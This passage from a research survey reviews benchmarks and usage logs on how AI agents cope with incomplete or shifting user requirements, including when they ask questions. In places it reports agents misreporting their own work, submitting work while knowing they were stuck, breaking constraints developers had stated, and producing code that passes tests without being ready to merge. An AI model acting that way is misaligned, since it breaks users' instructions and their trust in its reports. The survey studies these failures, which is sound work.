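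An agent that forgets a requirement the user has stated is failing to follow an instruction. A correction can therefore give the agent missing information without improving the finished work, especially if each new message makes an earlier one easier to forget. Some agents also stopped too soon. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could add the remaining requirements.

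Raghavendra and colleagues tested how much the user's manner mattered by trying a plainer simulated user that revealed the requirements more readily. With this user, GPT 5.5 solved 29.3% of the tasks instead of 25.3%, and Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% instead of 22.7%. Both still scored far below their results when everything was stated at once, so slow disclosure explains only a small part of the loss.

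The same experiment shows that a good agent can work out many unstated goals before anyone corrects it. The best models' opening plans covered more than 80% of the goals. In one task, the user made a brief request for better handling of imported author records. After exploring the code, GPT 5.5 wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100 for coverage, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19. The plan scores are probably a little high, because the grading model graded plans more leniently than finished code.

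### Requests that change during the conversation

Earlier work found that models do worse when information arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete problems into parts and revealed them over several turns. Tack and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models and added cases where the user changed their mind or switched tasks.

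The researchers built each conversation backwards from a problem in an existing benchmark. For the earlier turns, a language model generated related tasks for the user to complete first and values that the user would later change, such as New York to Brooklyn. By the end, the user had stated everything needed to solve the benchmark problem. The researchers scored only the final answer, using the benchmark's own answer as the test.

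The results for GPT 5.5 are below. Each type of change occurs twice in a conversation, so the last row includes six changes.

| How the request arrives | School mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
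| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Gradual disclosure lowered GPT 5.5's scores by 3 to 6 points in three of the four areas, so a model can now handle much of what the earlier study tested, at least in these tasks. Web research is a clear exception. Small differences in the coding column mean little, because it covers only 50 tasks, each worth two points.

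Task switches did the most harm in mathematics and database work. Tack and colleagues also asked an older model, GPT 5.1, to describe what the user currently wanted in the mathematics conversations. It was right 98% of the time after two new details, but only 82% after two task switches. So part of the problem is that the model loses track of the request.

When the researchers repeated the user's complete current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%. That was still below the 80% it reached when the request came in one message, perhaps because the old details remained in the conversation. A user who has made several corrections might therefore do better to start a new conversation with one complete instruction, although Tack and colleagues didn't test that.

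Three models scored 0% in coding when the request changed, but at least one of them, GPT 5.1, had often used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn. The researchers doubled the allowance for two other models that tended to reach the limit. The scores of 0% therefore don't measure how well those three models understood the user.

Errors can build up even when every instruction is clear. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, by Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), studies repeated document editing. If a model loses two rows while reordering a table, the user would rightly complain, but the instruction left out nothing the model needed. Each further edit, however good the correction behind it, also gives the model another chance to damage something the user has already approved.

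### A user who answers only when asked

The simulated users described so far volunteer information or react to submitted work. In *InteractWeb-Bench*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether agents would ask for what was missing. They rewrote complete descriptions of 101 websites in four ways each, producing 404 cases. One version leaves out most of the details, another buries them in chatter, a third replaces technical terms with moods and metaphors, and the fourth contains contradictory demands.

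The agent can question the user, write code, inspect the site in a browser and submit it. The user answers only the question asked and never reviews the site, so the experiment measures how well the agent learns what the user wants from questions rather than from corrections.

The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8% of the weighted requirements overall. It met 53.7% with the chatty instructions but only 26.5% with the short ones, so missing information did much more harm than irrelevant information. Yet it averaged only about one question per hundred tasks. It filled the gaps itself, and 62.4% of its sites contained something nobody had requested.

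Asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most, almost one per task, but met only 29.4% of the requirements. It was also a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't show that its questions were useless.

Agents that inspected their own sites tended to fix the visible fault without reconsidering whether they had understood the request, much like the TiGanEval agents that repaired one reported case but missed the rule behind it. This suggests that agents need to treat a fault as possible evidence about what the user wants, and that seeing an intermediate output isn't enough.

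It's hard to say how much of the low scores comes from missing information, because Wang, Hu and colleagues ran the complete instructions with only two of the nine models, both among the weaker ones. Those two met more requirements and added fewer unwanted elements than they had with the altered instructions. For the other seven, the experiment can't separate the effect of missing information from a lack of skill at building websites.

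### How closely simulated users resemble people

TiGanEval's simulated user is unusually good at reporting problems. A program detects every violated requirement, and the user then describes one consequence clearly. A real shopkeeper might not notice a double charge for weeks, or might blame the bank. In these respects the benchmark makes correction look easier than it is. But a real shopkeeper might also help the agent by listing several problems at once or mentioning a requirement before anything went wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't simulate users who volunteer requirements gradually or express only part of what they believe.

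They did check that the simulated user keeps to its script. They had the model regenerate 30 messages from recorded runs five times each. In 96% of the 150 new versions, the user reported exactly what it had observed. In one of the six exceptions, it complained about blank tracking pages that it had never seen. The check shows that the model follows its instructions reliably, but they didn't compare its messages with what a person would have written.

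Results can also depend on which model plays the user. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did. GPT 5.5 inspected the agent's work four to five times as often and gave more detailed criticism. The eight-point difference is only six tasks out of 75, so chance may explain some of it, but it is as large as many of the differences between agents.

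According to Raghavendra and colleagues, other recent studies warn that simulated users can be too cooperative and too similar in style, and can make agents look more successful than they are. Simulated users also don't get bored or settle for something good enough. The experienced users in the previous section often edited an output by hand instead of asking for a revision, and none of these benchmarks includes that option.

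TiGanEval's tasks are partly artificial. Claude Opus 5 produced the first versions, and human experts reviewed and repaired them. The model was told to withhold a minimum number of requirements. Another step checked whether agents did better with the full instruction than with the partial one, and sent back tasks that appeared defective. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether agents can find missing requirements, but the loss of 53 to 67 points is not an estimate of how much incomplete instructions reduce performance in everyday work. Every opening message in TiGanEval is incomplete, compared with 56% in the 100 real sessions that Liu and colleagues examined.

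TiGanEval also didn't test any Claude or Gemini models, so its figures may not apply to them. SWE-INTERACT and the study by Tack and colleagues tested models from one or both families, and most of those models also did worse when the user didn't state everything at once. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 dropped 24 points, but Sonnet 4.6 dropped less than 3.

Some newer benchmarks base their simulated users on real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilds 109 coding tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions and gives the simulated user the original person's goals. Stronger agents generally completed more of these tasks and needed fewer corrections. But *SWE-Together* kept only sessions with clear goals and results that a program could check, which probably excludes many of the people who didn't yet know what they wanted. *SWE-Journey* (2026) creates longer tasks and derives four kinds of user from real interactions,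 so agents have to work with users who behave differently from one another.

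## Experiments and practice in eliciting what is wanted

In most of the experiments with simulated users, an agent learned about a missing requirement by submitting work and waiting for a complaint. An agent can also try to draw the requirement out deliberately, which is called elicitation. The most familiar method is asking a question, but the agent can also show the user something to judge, or the two can agree beforehand on how to judge the result.

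| Method | What it reaches best | What it tends to miss | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Requirements the user knows but hasn't stated | Requirements the user hasn't formed, and facts nobody has found yet | A short answer, plus the interruption |
| Contrasting options | Unformed requirements | Anything that all the options get wrong | Reading and comparing several versions |
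| Early draft | Unformed requirements, and unexpressed ones the user forgot | Faults that don't show on the surface | Reading a longer piece of work, and a risk of settling for the first version |
| Plan for approval | Unexpressed requirements about scope and method, and unknown ones if the agent has investigated first | Choices the agent doesn't realize it is making | Reading a description and imagining the result |
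| Examples or tests agreed beforehand | Unexpressed requirements, and unformed ones about borderline cases | Qualities that are hard to test | The most effort before any work exists |

Researchers have studied questions much more than the other methods, partly because they are easy to test with simulated users.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a vague summary that left out much of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked from the original issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with the option to question a simulated user who had the original.

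The agents almost never asked questions unless their prompt told them to, so the researchers required them to ask in the main comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many issues as it had with the original text, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. These figures overstate what the questions achieved, because the agents could solve some issues from the summary alone. Some agents may also have seen the issues in training.

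A separate test measured whether models could tell a vague issue from a complete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this reasonably well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Some agents also made poor use of the answers they got. For example, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, then searched the code for them even after getting the answer.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, controlled more precisely what was missing. They removed one or two pieces of information from longer tasks, and sorted these pieces into four kinds:

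- The goal is what the agent should produce.
- Constraints are rules and thresholds, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer.
- Inputs are the files or data the agent should use.
- Context is background knowledge, such as which team "the team" means.

Researchers ran agents on each altered task to see whether the missing information mattered. On some tasks the agents always failed without it, on others their results varied, and on the rest they reliably worked it out. The final set has 285 incomplete instructions from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (tasks using external software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (difficult code repairs).

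The table gives the MCP-Atlas results for four of the five models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Model | Complete instruction | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

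Two of the scores are 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models could solve. Asking recovered more than half of the loss for three of the four models and a little under half for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

Asking questions helped more when a task was missing a constraint than when it was missing context. Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 92% of the tasks with context removed, and asking questions did not raise that rate. It solved 37% when a constraint was removed, and asking questions raised that by 41 points. An agent can often guess which team a message is for, but it has little basis for guessing a spending limit.

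Missing information can be harder to notice when a vague phrase takes its place. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues sometimes replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. The agent then often confidently chose the wrong file, whereas a complete omission was sometimes easier to spot.

They also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. When the user was waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions across 300 runs and gained 25.6 points on a measure of partial progress. When the user was a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed over minor details, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Halving the questions reduced the gain by only about a third, so the agent seems to have dropped some of its less useful questions first.

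### Gaps that appear only during the work

Some gaps in an agent's information become visible only after it has explored the project, so the user can't always answer every question at the start and then leave the agent alone. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around such gaps, half code repairs and half database queries. Each task has three to five "blockers", pieces of information the agent needs but can't find or reliably guess.

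One query asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". Another asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the data, but 11% when it could read only the task description. Most of the difference came from missing facts and ambiguous requests, since a reader can often spot a contradiction in the text itself.

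The agents could ask a simulated expert questions. The expert supplied the missing information if a question addressed a blocker and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The table again counts a task as solved if one of three runs succeeds.

| Model | Database queries, everything stated | Database queries, agent must ask | Code repairs, everything stated | Code repairs, agent must ask |
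|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These drops are much larger than in LHAW, mainly because a task fails if the agent misses even one blocker. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently. It finds all four in about 14% of runs, so with three runs it has about a 36% chance of finding all four at least once. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's score on the database queries. The researchers also discarded any task that models could often solve without asking, so the results don't show how often agents need to ask in ordinary work.

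The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented those failures.

### When a question stops being useful

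An agent that waits until it has explored a project may ask better questions, but by then it may have built a lot on a wrong guess. To measure the effect of this delay, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of LHAW's incomplete instructions, prevented the agents from asking questions, and inserted a message with the missing information at a set point. They defined that point as a percentage of the actions an agent usually needed with a complete instruction. If it usually needed 20, the 30% message arrived after its sixth action.

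They expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent commits to a guess:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of receiving the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 60% of those actions depend on it, the answer is worth at most 40% of its value at the start. The goal affects nearly every action, so Gulati and colleagues expected answers about the goal to lose value quickly. Answers about inputs should lose value more slowly, because only some steps use the data.

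| Benchmark and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but helped little by the midpoint. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions and usually have one correct approach, so a wrong start takes up much of the task. In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues conclude that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, because even answers at 90% raised the success rate considerably.

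The formula assumes that an agent can't undo its actions, but agents can often rewrite code. A late question may therefore still be worthwhile for a draft report or an unpublished program, but much less worthwhile after an agent has sent an email. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns may be due to chance. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions, so the timing could make little difference.

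Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Together, these findings suggest that an agent should confirm what it is supposed to produce before it starts, then ask about other gaps as it finds them. The agent would benefit from exploring before it changes anything, since reading files commits it to very little.

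### Training an assistant to ask

Training may be one reason models so rarely ask questions. It often rewards each reply on its own, and a complete answer usually looks more helpful than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply for what happens in the rest of the conversation. The method simulates the next few exchanges with a user who has a hidden goal, then scores the conversation on how well it achieves the goal, how engaging it is and how much text it contains. A question can earn a high reward if the user's answer leads to a better document later.

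Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, this way and reported an average improvement of 18.5% over the best untrained version on three kinds of task. The absolute gains were modest; accuracy on hard mathematics problems, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a writing study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to judge when to ask questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received a score for the share of blockers it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped it repair code.

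They interpret this as a general ability to recognize uncertainty that the agent can't resolve alone. But every task in both areas had several blockers, so the model may partly have learned to expect them. A test with many complete instructions would show whether it also learned when not to ask.

Real users may stop answering before the agent has asked all its questions, so their order matters. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user who wants restaurant recommendations for Mumbai and avoids spicy food. One model asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while another first asked about regional dishes and festivals and got the same information only with its fifth.

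In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to use a limited number of questions well. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the remainder into a request for an image. The model asked a simulated user questions and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details in that description.

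Some simulated users answered every question, while others could stop at any point. An impatient user's limit p followed this rule:

P(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

Here B is the maximum number of questions and b is any number up to that maximum. With B = 10, the user has about a 35% chance of stopping after five questions or fewer.

With patient users and one question for each hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the model trained on patient users recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the two recovered about the same amount, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. Training on impatient users gave no clear advantage with impatient users. The model trained on them recovered 65.9% of the details, and the model trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. When the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they tended to stop too early.

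M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They did this six times, three with the untrained model and three with the model trained on patient users.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
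| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity score compares numerical representations of the images, and the study doesn't show whether people would notice a gain this small. The trained model's questions were also about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers, so counting questions misses part of the effort. Pu and colleagues treated asking several things in one question as a fault, but it may be sensible when a user will answer only three questions.

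The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had an answer available. The study is good evidence that training can help an assistant elicit requirements that real people haven't expressed, but it doesn't test whether training helps when people haven't yet formed their requirements.

### Showing options to people who can't answer yet

Someone who asks for an essay with "maybe a unique tone" may not be able to say which tone they mean. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to help users who are still working out what they want. A tree represents what a simulated user could come to want, with general requirements at the top and more specific ones below. A user might first want a poem that "includes an animal". Below that is "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and a pet in an indoor setting.

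To build a tree, a language model lists the requirements that an existing story, article or drawing satisfies. It then makes them more general in several steps and arranges the results in a hierarchy. The simulated user begins with only a few of the most general requirements.

At any point, the user can discover only the requirements directly below ones they already have. In symbols, if I is the set of discovered requirements, the next ones available are

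R(I) = {v : parent(v) ∈ I and v ∉ I}

The user can't request anything they haven't discovered. A user who knows only that they want a pet may ask for "another type of pet" but not for a cat. If the assistant writes a poem about a cat, or asks whether the pet should be a cat, the user discovers that requirement and can talk about it from then on. A near miss, such as a poem about a hamster, brings the user slightly closer to discovering it, and enough near misses make the requirement first vaguely familiar and then fully discovered.

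Under this rule, an open question such as "What type of pet?" gets no useful answer, because the user doesn't know yet. A question that names a possibility works the same way as an example.

The reward for each reply is

reward = (new requirements discovered) − (length penalty, at most 1)

A reply that reveals two requirements therefore earns at least 1 point, however long it is. The penalty discourages the model from listing every possibility.

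Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. The score below is the share of requirements the user discovered, excluding those that every model revealed and those that none did. The last row for each model shows the version with the most training.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
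| Llama, prompted to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM (based on Llama) | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, trained with DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, prompted to help users discover what they want | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, trained with DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

CollabLLM did worse than the untrained Llama model on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues explain that its training had mainly taught it to ask clarifying questions, which these users couldn't answer. Prompted Llama had the same problem. Prompted Qwen more often offered concrete options, and its scores rose or stayed the same.

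The rules of the simulation make this result likely, because they prevent the simulated user from answering an open question about an undiscovered requirement. A real person may think about such a question and form a preference on the spot. In Wu and colleagues' own study, people who wrote documents with CollabLLM were more satisfied than those who used an ordinary model. The simulated comparison shows that questions work badly if people can't answer them, but not how often that happens.

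An assistant also has to develop some of the options it offers. The untrained Qwen model usually produced one version after another, even when the user's feedback was vague. An early stage of training made it offer new options or ask questions almost constantly. The model with the best discovery score in creative writing mixed the two approaches, which helps because developing one option can reveal more specific preferences about it. In one conversation about a fugitive, three contrasting versions helped the user discover they wanted a cyberpunk setting.

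A model that helps a user discover a preference may still fail to act on it. Even with the trained models, the finished work satisfied well under half of the most specific requirements. For Llama in creative writing, the version that revealed the most requirements satisfied slightly fewer of them than the untrained model did (28.4% against 30.0%).

In a study with 75 people, each participant wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three Qwen models. Of those who used the DiscoverLLM version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. People using the DiscoverLLM version were also happier with their final text and more satisfied early in the conversation. Some said it had anticipated what they wanted, but others found the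 options overwhelming, and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

The study didn't include CollabLLM, so it can't confirm with real people that a model trained mainly to ask questions does worse.

The simulation also assumes that users never abandon a requirement once they have discovered it. Kim and colleagues checked this in their 75 conversations and found a real reversal in only four. This supports the assumption for low-stakes writing tasks that take about 15 minutes, but people may change their minds more often when they plan a holiday over several weeks. In an earlier experiment, people grading tweet summaries sometimes relaxed a rule after seeing more examples, which the simulation can't represent.

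A second assumption is that the assistant can reveal only preferences the user is already inclined to have. Real options may also create preferences, and rewarding a model for each new requirement does not train it to distinguish the preferences it reveals from those it creates.

### Plans and tests agreed in advance

A plan takes less effort to change than a finished piece of work. Writing one also makes the agent state some of its assumptions, which can prompt questions. When Pu and colleagues compared ways of prompting GPT-5.2, the agents that made explicit plans asked questions in 80% of runs, more than any others. They also did well on tasks that agents couldn't solve without the missing information, but a simpler method did better overall.

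A user can approve a plan without noticing what is wrong with it, as the shopkeeper might approve a plan to retry timed-out payments. TiGanEval's separate planning phase didn't close the gap either, although nobody reviewed those plans. A plan is most useful when it includes the evidence for each important choice, because the user can then correct wrong beliefs as well as wrong steps.

Examples and tests make a requirement more exact. A user who struggles to define "top customer" can probably still pick out the top customers from a group of ten. In 2022, Shuvendu Lahiri and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed a similar method for code. Their system suggests tests, the user says whether each one describes the right behavior, and the system discards code that is inconsistent with the answers.

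Agreed tests can also become a proxy for what the user wants. METR reviewed AI-written code and found many changes that passed the tests but weren't ready to merge. Tests suit requirements with a clear right answer, such as charging a customer only once per order, but the user still has to check the parts that the tests don't cover.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers publish rules for how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude distinguishes a person's immediate request from the goal behind it and from the unstated standards the result should meet. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the person "really"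 wants.

Under the constitution, Claude should look for ways to keep working during long tasks, because waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time. For instance, it can make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be most willing to stop for confirmation just before a destructive action.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also tell models to address what a request implies without overstepping. If something is unclear, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. In a live conversation, it can often state a reasonable assumption, give a first answer based on it, and then ask for clarification. Both companies therefore want the model to compare asking a question with offering a draft, roughly as in the earlier calculation, though neither gives it numbers to use.

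Products support several of these methods. As Trinh and colleagues note, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and the coding tools Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent can read files but waits for approval before it edits them. When Google launched its research agent, Deep Research, in December 2024, it let users revise the agent's plan before the search began. OpenAI's deep research, launched two months later, usually asked a few questions first.

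These features let an agent ask but leave it to judge when, except where the product requires approval. The benchmarks suggest that this judgment is the weaker part. However, Trinh and colleagues tested the models in a general research setup, not in these products, whose own instructions may lead the models to ask more often.

### One task from request to result

An invented example shows how the methods can work together. A teacher asks an agent to "write the letter to parents about the castle trip". The agent can access the school calendar, the class lists, the coach booking and last year's letter.

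The agent reads these files before asking anything. It finds that the coach has 49 seats, but the 52 pupils on the class lists and the five adults need 57. The teacher had booked the coach before three pupils joined the school and forgotten about seats for the adults. This is an unknown requirement, and a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" wouldn't have revealed it. The agent shows her the two numbers and asks what to do. She books a larger coach, which raises the price by £2 per child.

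The agent then asks whether she will print the letter or email it. She answers at once that she will print it, because some families don't read school emails. That means it has to fit on one page with a reply slip. She knew this but hadn't thought to say it. The agent could have guessed from last year's letter, but the whole layout depends on the answer, so the question is worth her time.

The teacher has no clear idea of how the letter should read. The agent writes two short openings instead of asking what tone she wants. One is a friendly paragraph about the castle, and the other is a list with the date, cost and things to bring. She prefers the list. Seeing the cost so prominently also makes her realize that some parents may worry about it, so she asks for a line about financial help directly underneath. She had no view on where that line should go until she saw the openings.

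Before writing the full letter, they agree on two checks. A parent should be able to find the return time without reading every paragraph, and the total on the reply slip should be correct for a family with two children on the trip. The second check reveals something else the teacher hadn't mentioned, the school's discount for siblings.

The full draft passes both checks. The teacher doesn't remember that several children came without lunch last year until she reads the list, and she then asks the agent to put the packed lunch in bold. The agent makes that one change and doesn't alter the parts she has already approved. It then waits for her permission to print, because a printed letter is harder to correct than a file.

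After two questions, one choice, a short discussion of the checks and one reading of the draft, the process has still missed that the trip falls on a religious holiday several families celebrate. The holiday isn't in the school calendar, the teacher doesn't know about it, and neither the options nor the draft gave her a reason to think of it. She finds out when the first reply slips come back.

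## Records of real use

Logs of ordinary work contain the corrections that real people send, and a few reports describe what happened when a correction came too late. Unlike researchers' benchmarks, ordinary work doesn't come with a complete list of requirements.

### How often developers push back

Most of the available logs come from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who use Entire, an open-source logging tool, and agree to share their logs from public projects. The tool links each session to the commits (saved sets of changes) that follow it, so the researchers can see which of the agent's lines the developer kept. They released a first version in April 2026 and a much larger one in September.

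| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Almost 6,000 | Roughly 18,000 |
| Projects | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions with Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Turns in which the user pushes back or interrupts | 44% | 50.2% |
| Agent-written code that survives into commits | 44.3% | 59.4% |

A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. The September figure of 50.2% covers only Claude Code. Users pushed back in a message after about 46% of prompts, and they interrupted the agent while it was working in about 4% or 5% of turns. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%. A 2026 study by Anthropic had reported a much higher share, which surprised Baumann and colleagues. The difference may arise because developers on public projects work differently from Anthropic's customers in general.

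The share of surviving code rose by 15 percentage points between the two releases. Better agents may be one reason, but the number of projects also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed. Rates of pushback and interruption stayed fairly stable from January to September, so the increase from 44% to 50% may also come from a different sample.

Discarded code is weak evidence of a specification gap, because a developer may throw away an experiment that did exactly what they asked. However, the dataset leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, so the true survival rate is probably lower than 59%.

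A language model also sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. Users rarely changed the goal. In the April release, they did so in 5% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 10% of the others. For example, one user asked the agent to hide a command, then decided to remove it.

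These developers may not have known everything they wanted from the start. Someone who asks for a narrower sidebar after seeing a wide one has kept the same goal but may have formed the requirement on the spot. Pushback was most common, at 74%, in messages about the visible parts of websites and apps and in messages about faults in version-control records. People would be expected to need to see a result in the first group, but the second has nothing to do with appearance, so needing to see something first doesn't explain all the pushback.

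Users also often intervene before any code exists. Claude Code's step of presenting a plan for approval makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. This is partly because the product stops there for a decision. Still, these users redirected the agent after seeing a plan, which is an intermediate output.

### What counts as pushback

The researchers' categories don't separate specification gaps from other problems. Their instructions to the labelling model define corrections to include both complaints that the agent disregarded an instruction ("I said X not Y") and changes of mind ("actually, let's do X instead"). A report that the code crashes also counts as pushback, although the cause may be the agent's lack of skill.

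A request to change a button to blue counts as ordinary progress, but the user may have discovered that preference only after seeing the button. Some requests counted as ordinary progress can therefore be unrecognized specification gaps.

In one session, a user asked for an update to a README file, the page that introduces a project, but the agent started running installation commands. The request had left nothing out, and the user interrupted to repeat it word for word.

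The labels are also uncertain. Two people agreed on whether a message was pushback for 94% of a test sample, but the model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human labels only 79% of the time. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, the true rate behind the observed 46% is about 43%. If every mistake is a message wrongly labelled as pushback, the true rate is only 25%. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the model's labels at face value.

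### What the complaints are about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the reasons for pushback. It analyzes 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Of these sessions, 5,785 come from the April release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The rest come from SpecStory, a tool that saves developers' conversations with agents.

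GPT-5.4 read each full session and picked out episodes in which the developer's messages revealed a breakdown, and it had to support each one with quotations. A second pass rejected 46% of the candidates. Some were based on behavior that the developer never objected to, and others attributed fault to the agent based on files that the log didn't contain. This left 16,118 episodes, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

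This method finds trouble much less often than SWE-chat finds pushback. In command-line sessions, the type that SWE-chat also records, Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns, while SWE-chat found pushback after 46% of prompts. One episode can contain several complaints about the same problem, and the second pass removed doubtful cases. The 46% figure is therefore better understood as a measure of how much users steer agents than of how often agents fail them.

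An episode can have more than one label, so the columns in the following table add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| The agent misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
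| The code was faulty | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| The agent misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
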